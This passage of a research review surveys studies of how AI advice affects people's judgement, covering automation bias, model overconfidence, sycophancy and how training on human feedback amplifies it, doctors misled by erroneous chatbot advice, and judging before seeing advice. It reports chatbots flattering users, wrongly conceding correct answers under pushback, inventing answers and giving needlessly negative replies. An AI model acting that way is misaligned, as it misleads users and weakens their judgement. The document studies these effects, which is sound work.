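In all three, people kept making the AI's mistake after they stopped getting its help. The 2026 experiment also moved the AI's error to pictures with 60% dark cells, and people's mistakes shifted to those pictures too. This makes it unlikely that people erred just because one type of picture was confusing.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had relied on the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. To see whether the AI's influence would spread to new cases, the researchers included five unassisted pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions did not cover. In the second experiment of 2023, people who had worked with the AI put on average 2.9 of the five in the category that matched its error, compared with 2.2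 for the others. Slow adjustment would not explain a shift toward that category, so at least some people had probably learned a rule.

Noticing mistakes did not reliably protect people. In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's advice. But nobody told them the right answers during the main task, so someone who kept seeing the same unexpected label might have wondered whether they had misunderstood the instructions.

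The 2023 paper's description of the influence as long-term is too strong. Participants saw the unassisted pictures straight after the assisted ones, and the whole session in the 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes. None of these studies brought participants back the next day. The same two researchers also ran the replication, using nearly the same task, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of decision.

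Their 2026 paper mainly tested warnings. In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made the AI's mistake 13% of the time while it was helping them, compared with 29% for students who read nothing about its accuracy. The difference was reliable only in the second half of the critical pictures. In the second experiment, a more general warning roughly halved the mistakes, both while the AI was helping and afterward.

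In the third experiment, people who had read the general warning made the mistake 32% of the time with the AI and 15% afterwards, compared with 35% and 24% for people who had not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced the lasting bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had help. But that doesn't show the warning worked, which would take a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

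### Overconfidence passed to users

Language models can also affect how sure people are of their answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) combined facts from a public database to make 10,000 yes-or-no questions. For example, they could combine the facts that a person lives in Kyoto and that Kyoto is in Japan to ask whether the person lives in Japan. The models were unlikely to have seen these exact questions in training, so they had to work out the answers.

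All five models were overconfident. GPT-3.5 was right 35% of the time, but its average confidence was 94%, a gap of 59 points. OpenAI's o1 had the smallest gap. It was right 73% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%. People who answered some of the same questions were right 66% of the time and estimated that they were right 70% of the time.

Small differences in the models' confidence corresponded to large differences in their accuracy. At 100% confidence, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time. Its accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points for every ten-point drop in confidence, so at 90% confidence it was right only about 54% of the time.

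Models also don't necessarily learn from a poor performance. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at trivia and other tasks. The people and the models were both too optimistic beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterward.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether models make their users overconfident. They analysed responses from 1,161 people, who each answered ten questions, said how sure they were, and then could revise their answers and confidence. Before revising, some saw a model's answer, some saw its answer and stated confidence, and the rest saw neither. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

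| What people saw | Correct, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The models helped people answer correctly, but people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. Overconfidence more than doubled in both groups that saw a model's answer.

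Compared with people who saw nothing new, those who saw only the model's answer (the middle row) were overconfident by 4.2 points more, and those who also saw its confidence by 7.6 points more. People in the middle row never saw how confident the model was, so they must have overestimated its accuracy themselves. Only the extra 3.4 points can come from the model's stated confidence.

Nearly all the change occurred when people were already unsure. When they saw only the model's answer, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0. When they also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. Advice was least useful when models were 80% to 90% confident. It did not improve accuracy but made people at least 13 points more overconfident, presumably because an answer given with that much confidence sounds likely to be right.

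Whether this does harm depends on what people do with their confidence. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether her lease lets her leave after six months. If she only has to answer yes or no, she gains from advice that is right more often than she is. But if the chatbot takes her from 60% sure to 90% sure, she may put down a deposit on another flat without checking the lease. Sun and colleagues show with a mathematical model that when people invest according to how sure they are, they can lose more from the extra overconfidence than they gain from the extra accuracy.

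### From classifiers to advisers

None of these experiments tested a complete loop with a language model. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes how biased output could influence people's decisions, and how records of those decisions could then enter the text and ratings that train the next model. In hiring experiments it cites, people who worked with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost completely. This suggests that bias can pass from a machine to people, but it doesn't show that the resulting decisions made a later model more biased.

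In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for bias passing from machines to people outside the laboratory, on the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and checked whether the site's forecasts had moved towards those of three language models. They had, but mostly because both sets of forecasts were closer to what eventually happened. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

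This is weak evidence that people resist a machine's bias. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to defer to them. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, but used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out later, so the forecasters could not have consulted those models.

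Mixing people and models does not always make things worse. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises two experiments from that year. In one, groups revised stories. The stories lost variety when every member was a language model, while mixed groups balanced creativity and variety better. Early results from the other suggested that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks. Neither outcome measures bias, but both suggest that people can dampen the models' effects on a group.

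A language model also gives its user more information than a classifier does. Participants in the face and tissue experiments saw only a label, without reasons. A chatbot that recommends Mill Street can explain why, which could make a biased recommendation more persuasive or its weaknesses easier to spot.

Choice-supportive bias would also have to spread differently, because it has no fixed direction. The classifier pushed everyone towards "sad", whereas choice-supportive bias makes Anna favour Mill Street and would make someone who chose Park Road favour Park Road. A chatbot that overrated Mill Street for everyone would worsen Anna's bias and might reduce the other person's. To strengthen both people's bias, it would have to favour whatever each had chosen.

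That kind of loop could run within a single conversation, without any retraining. Dohnány and colleagues propose a similar loop for beliefs in general, in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases reinforce each other over many exchanges. They are mainly concerned with vulnerable users and mental illness, and they offer a framework for research, not an experiment. The loop they describe depends on the chatbot responding to what the user already believes, which the classifier could not do because it never saw the participants' answers.

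## Advisers that side with a decision the user has made

Unlike the classifier in the face experiment, a chatbot usually has evidence of what its user thinks, because people describe what they have done and ask whether they were right. A sycophantic model will tend to approve, defending the user's choice rather than one of its own.

### How often models approve

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the person had done or planned, 39% of the human replies approved, compared with an average of about 87% for the models, a difference of 48 percentage points. The abstract says "49% more often", but Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a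 Korean article on the study, points out that the figures only make sense as a difference in percentage points, not a ratio.

The approval rate of nearly nine in ten excludes replies that took no clear side, which made up about 70% of a typical model's replies. Users would therefore hear approval less often than the rate suggests. Models still approved much more often than people when Cheng and colleagues counted the excluded replies in other ways.

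The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder, a news site, describes one case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

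The 51% is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and would have sided with the writer about half the time by choosing at random. Showing a lean towards the user would require a comparison with posts whose writers the readers had cleared. A third set, of 6,560 statements, avoids this problem because nearly all of them described something that an adviser shouldn't encourage, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved in 47% of their clear verdicts.

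### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two of them, people imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite (Cheng and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

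Afterwards, participants rated on scales from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
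| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After criticism, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval.

Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying who wrote the reply changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They rated approving replies 9% to 15% better, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to use the approving chatbot again. People described the approving chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one, so they apparently didn't notice that it would have approved of almost anything.

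These experiments compare an approving chatbot with a critical one, so the gap of 1.04 in the live chats could mean that approval made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is also unknown who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. The critical chatbot condemned everyone, so some of the people it made less certain may have been right. The imagined conflicts can at least be judged against the Reddit readers' verdict.

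*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary chatbot (a popular model without special instructions). People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer messages to it. The ordinary chatbot's effects resembled those of the agreeing one. These results concern enjoyment and effort, so they don't show how much an ordinary chatbot changes people's belief that they are right.

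### A job just accepted

Suppose Ben got two job offers. An insurer offered £3,000 a year more, while a charity offered two days a week working from home and a training budget. He pasted both offers into a chatbot last week, and yesterday he accepted the insurer's. Now he goes back to the conversation, says he took the job for the pay and the training, and asks whether it was a good decision.

Ben has credited the job he chose with a good feature of the one he rejected. This type of choice-supportive misremembering has the most evidence behind it. A flattering reply would congratulate him on finding an employer that pays well and invests in its staff. Ben may take this as a second opinion, although it only repeats his mistake, and he would then be surer of his decision partly for a false reason.

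In a better reply, the chatbot would agree that the pay is a real advantage, then point out that the training budget was part of the charity's offer, along with the two days at home. It might suggest that Ben ask the insurer to pay for a course before he starts. The chatbot can correct him only because both offers are in its context. If Ben had described them from memory, it could not have caught the error, but it could still have asked what advantages the other job had.

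The claim that flattery would strengthen choice-supportive bias in this way is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues studied conflicts between people. It is plausible given their exploratory finding that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A flattering reply to Ben could similarly leave out the charity.

Support may be the better response when a decision is final. If the charity has hired someone else, a list of what Ben gave up could make him regret his choice without giving him anything to act on. Sharot and colleagues also suggested that liking a choice can help people commit to it. But the chatbot can encourage Ben without confirming that the insurer offered training, and he will need an accurate memory of the two offers when he next changes jobs or advises a friend. None of these experiments varied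 whether a decision could be undone, so they cannot show when encouragement does more good than a reminder of the alternative.

### Why training can favour agreement

Early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tended to judge a piece of writing more favourably when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also gave way under mild pressure. When the user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly.

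Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic's crowd workers had compared. They used GPT-4 to label the replies for 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's preferences. Agreement was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Its influence was modest, because no feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

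The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on these comparisons, showed a similar preference. Sharma and colleagues had it score replies to users who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time.

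Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such preferences into more sycophancy. In an idealised version of training on human feedback, the probability of each reply is proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a chatbot would flatter Ben 30% of the time before training and answer candidly 70% of the time. If raters prefer the flattering reply in 60 of 100 comparisons, its reward is higher by ln(60/40), and training multiplies its odds by 1.5 for each unit of β. The chatbot then flatters Ben 39% of the time when β is 1, 59% when it is 3 and 76% when it is 5. The raters' preference never changes, but the chatbot ends up flattering Ben more often than raters preferred flattery.

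By the same formula, training can also reduce sycophancy if candid replies score higher. They can score higher on average even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the reward reflects how strong each preference is. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing reply by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons but reject it by 90% to 10% in a tenth, the log-odds for the agreeing reply add up to 9 × 0.2 − 2.2 = −0.4, so the candid replies score higher on average.

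Shapira and colleagues measured this balance on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others.

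This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects from training Claude 2 on feedback. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, but others did not. Sycophancy was also present before it began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

### How much agreement do raters want?

Raters sometimes reward agreement that is correct, as when an adviser agrees with Ben that the insurer pays more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separates claims that deserve agreement from claims that do not. In three collections of human comparisons, it calculates how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

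| Collection | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the collections, raters favoured agreement more when the user was factually correct than when the user was wrong about morals or relationships. This weakens the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters like flattery. A model could still learn from these comparisons to agree even with users who are wrong, because raters have good reason to favour agreement when many of the users in a dataset are correct.

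Chatbot Arena is the exception, and its largest figure in the table is for the kind of question that Cheng and colleagues studied. Chatbot Arena may differ because its visitors judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who wrote the prompt reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they share any mistake in it. The comparison doesn't test this, since the three collections also differ in their questions and instructions.

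Developers train models using language models as judges as well as human raters, and a judge that scores replies for empathy or supportiveness may reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges instructed either to emphasise or to play down such values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it, so the result shows that judges can cause sycophancy but not that they usually do.

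### Sycophancy in 2026 and what developers changed

Sycophancy became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The company withdrew the update and acknowledged the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the changes had weakened a reward signal that kept sycophancy in check, so training gave more weight to pleasing the user immediately. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI also said it had not focused enough on people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice, and that it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

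The most detailed figures from real use are in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier labelled Claude as sycophantic in 9% of these, rising to 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user had pushed back and 9% otherwise, which fits the over-reaction to opposing advice that Kumaran and colleagues found.

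The 9% can't be compared with the 87% from Cheng and colleagues to measure progress, because Anthropic looked for excessive agreement across whole conversations, while Cheng and colleagues counted every clear approval, deserved or not. Anthropic also used one of its own models as the classifier, which may miss some sycophancy.

Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, using the kinds of pushback that had made Claude give way. During training, the model produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written constitution. Anthropic tested the resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, on real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic. This test is demanding because the flattering replies are presented to the new model as its own, and it tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about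 relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Much else changed between the two versions, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

Information about a user can still bring back a chatbot's sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, as a chatbot with memory might receive it. Inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average. Conversations that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when they came from a different person. Long analytical texts slightly reduced it.

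A model that flatters users less can also discourage them more. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly negative. A model with that fault might correct Ben about the training budget and then talk him out of a job that suits him.

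## People given wrong advice, before and after judging for themselves

If a chatbot wrongly advised Ben to turn down a job that suited him, the harm would depend on how far its reply moved him. Psychologists measure this as the weight of advice, meaning how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

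For example, Ben guesses that the journey to his new office takes 30 minutes. A chatbot estimates 60, and he settles on 40. He moved 10 of the 30 minutes between the two estimates, so the weight he gave the advice is one third. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, 1 that he adopted it completely, and a negative weight that he moved away from it.

### How much weight advice deserves

If the chatbot is as good at such estimates as Ben and makes different errors, he should usually give its advice a weight of about a half. Suppose the journey takes 50 minutes. Ben's guess of 30 is too low and the chatbot's guess of 60 is too high, so the errors partly cancel, and the average of 45 is closer than either guess. Ben should give more weight to a better adviser and less to a worse one.

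Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. They also found that people quickly form a view of how good an adviser is, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that earlier research put the average weight people give advice at about 0.3. People seem to rely more on advice from algorithms, with a weight of 0.45 in one study and 0.54 in another, where family doctors estimated patients' risk of cancer.

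One explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for someone else's, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) suggest in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*. This should matter less with a chatbot, which usually gives reasons with its answer. People also often discount advice that is far from their own judgement, although *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first.

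The weight alone doesn't show whether advice helped. For that, researchers also need to know who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when a person and an adviser disagree:

| First judgement | Advice | Person keeps the first judgement | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Avoids the adviser's error | Shows automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Misses a correction | Accepts a correction |

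Someone who simply becomes more stubborn will avoid more errors when the advice is wrong (first row) but miss more corrections when it is right (second row). An experiment that gives people only wrong advice can't detect those missed corrections.

### Pathologists and an AI's estimates

Rosbach and colleagues measured the effects in both rows with experts doing a routine part of their job. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. More than half of them had over 15 years' experience. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working image-recognition system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

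The experts did better with the AI. The table shows how far their estimates were from the true percentage, on average.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a sample needs for one common type of DNA test. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 decisions made with the AI, the expert's estimate moved across the threshold to match the AI's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, which were about 7% of all decisions. In many of the 560 decisions the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate of introduced mistakes must have been higher when its suggestion was wrong.

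The experts' average error fell even though these switches did more harm than good. This is possible because an estimate can become much more accurate without crossing 25%, for instance by moving from 80% to 60% when the truth is 55%.

Some of the 38 mistakes would probably have happened without the AI. An expert who puts an image at 24% one day may well put it at 26% two weeks later. No group judged the images twice without help, so it is unclear how often this happens. The experts also always used the AI in the second round, so practice could explain some of the improvement, though the two-week gap makes this less likely.

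Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. There were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their average weight of advice, on a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

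Rosbach and colleagues describe the influence of the AI's estimate as anchoring. Across all decisions, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the expert's final estimate, and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. But the AI's estimate was useful evidence, unlike the arbitrary numbers in many anchoring experiments, so giving it nearly half the weight was not in itself a mistake.

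The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still influenced them. Chance may exaggerate the difference, as in the free-choice experiment, because an expert whose first estimate was badly off would tend to get closer to an accurate AI's estimate on a second attempt, even without seeing it.

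More experienced experts relied on the AI less. This protects them from its errors but, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, may also lead them to neglect good advice.

### Doctors given a chatbot's mistakes

The pathologists saw a number and some markings on the image, but a language model's output can also include arguments for a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

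The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

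| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covers all six patients, but the errors concerned only three. If the errors affected only those three, they lowered the score for them by about 28 points.

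The trial had no group without a chatbot, though, so the gap between its two groups combines the harm from bad recommendations with the benefit of good ones. The trial shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal, even to doctors with training, but it doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone.

A later trial tested a way to help doctors spot the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light next to each recommendation, coloured according to ratings by three other language models.

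Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues may have made them more careful, but the traffic light also gave them new information about which recommendations were wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that they became better at judging advice themselves. It does suggest that a second opinion from other models can help if those models don't make the same mistakes.

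Asking a model to explain its advice may help less than people hope. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

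### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People without a good answer can also decline to give one, which avoids acting on a false belief. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

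The researchers designed the questions to make the AI wrong by asking about details that people rarely mention online. Step 3.5 Flash invented an answer almost every time. The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Live answers from the AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 2. Saved answers from the AI, on request | 44% | 3% |
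| 3. As 2, with a question about confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 4. As 2, without the confidence question | 32% | 2% |
| 5. The AI's answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |

Averaged over the conditions without payment for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and 9.2% were correct with its wrong advice. Many participants must therefore have given a wrong answer to a question they would have got right on their own.

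They were also much more confident with the AI, averaging 75.9 out of 100 in the third experiment, compared with 29.6 without it. The people who declined to answer were presumably unsure, but there were too few of them to explain the gap. Even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the average for everyone else without the AI would have been only about 36.

In some conditions, participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. This made them a little more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for the AI's answer 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. In the fourth experiment, people saw a reminder of the stakes before each question, and those with AI access declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. Without the AI, people facing the same stakes declined 41% of the time.

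People with the AI put their chance of being right at about 74%. Rewards and penalties were equal, so answering was worthwhile whenever that chance was above 50%. Answering therefore made sense given their trust in the AI, and their mistake was to trust it that much on this kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that.

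Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually right, so their results show what happens when people rely on an AI that is wrong, not how often reliance leaves them worse off. When they tried the questions on three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest question but were often correct on the rest.

Marcoccia and colleagues also contrast their results with the usual finding that people give advice too little weight. The two results may be compatible, because people in advice experiments normally give their own estimate before seeing anyone else's. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people could consult the AI before they had thought of an answer, and in the fifth experiment they could hardly avoid doing so.

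### Judging before seeing the advice

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios. One group recorded a judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation, a second saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Six of the recommendations agreed with experts and six were misleading. An answer counted as correct only if the trainee picked the same teaching plan and the same reason as the experts.

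When the recommendation was misleading, judging before seeing it raised trainees' odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.91 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 40% of trainees who saw the advice first had been right, about 56% of those who judged first would have been. Trainees who judged first were also much less likely to copy the misleading recommendation in full (odds ratio 0.40).

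When the recommendation was good, trainees who judged first had slightly lower odds of being right than those who saw the advice first (odds ratio 0.82, confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial doesn't rule out that judging first reduces accuracy. If 80% of trainees who saw good advice first had been right, the best estimate for those who judged first would be 77%, with an interval from about 71% to 82%.

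Whether judging first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the advice is misleading. With these invented starting figures, it raises accuracy by 16 percentage points when advice is misleading and lowers it by about 3 when advice is good, so it would help overall if more than about 17% of recommendations were misleading. At the unfavourable end of the interval for good advice, that threshold would be about 37%. Half of the recommendations in the trial were misleading, a much higher share than most people would tolerate from an adviser.

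The trial took place at one university, used written scenarios in a fixed order, and did not test why judging first helped. Trainees who had to commit to an answer may have studied the scenario more closely and so noticed the error in the recommendation, and they may also have kept their answer because it was their own.

Other evidence also suggests that early advice has more influence. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews swayed people most when they came before the reviews. People who had read the reviews first often didn't revise their opinion at all. But the order may matter less when the advice is good. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion.

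### The cost of having an answer to defend

If choosing an answer makes people think better of it, then recording a first judgement could protect them from bad advice by making them resist all advice. That seems to have happened in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Some saw an AI's findings along with each image, and others saw them only after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

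Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel measured how much having an opinion hurts people when others' advice is useful. In their first study, 34 students estimated the calories in various foods, saw five other people's estimates for each, and then gave a final answer. Another 33 students saw six estimates but not the name of the food, so they couldn't form their own opinion.

| Estimate | Average error, in calories |
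|---|---|
| Students who knew the food, before advice | 91.2 |
| Students who knew the food, after advice | 76.2 |
| Students who did not know the food | 66.0 |
| Simple average of the six estimates | about 55 |

Advice helped the students who knew which food they were judging, but they would have done better without knowing. They left their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time, and their final error was about the same as they would have got by averaging just two estimates. They were still more confident than the students who didn't know the food.

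In a second study, the 89 students did not have to record a first estimate. Their errors were almost the same as before: 76.0 for students who knew the food and 66.1 for those who did not. So the extra error came from having an opinion, and writing it down seems to have added little. The comparison is between different sets of students, but it suggests that people form an opinion even when nobody asks for one. If so, leaving out the step where Anna records her first impression of the flats would do little to make her more open to good advice.

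Advice was also unusually likely to help in the calorie task, because participants received several independent estimates from people as knowledgeable as themselves, and averaging such estimates cancels many of their errors. If Anna consults a single chatbot that overrates Mill Street, there are no other advisers' estimates to offset its error, and having her own opinion might keep her from following it.

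People seem to hold on to a first answer partly because they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people had answered a question differently from an AI. The more confident people were in their first answer, the lower their odds of adopting the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody manipulated people's confidence, so it can't show that confidence caused them to keep their answers.

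People can reject advice and still become less confident in their own answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. Participants predicted how much money another player had given them, then saw a contradictory estimate, supposedly from an AI. Their confidence fell, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the drop could have come from asking people about the same prediction twice.

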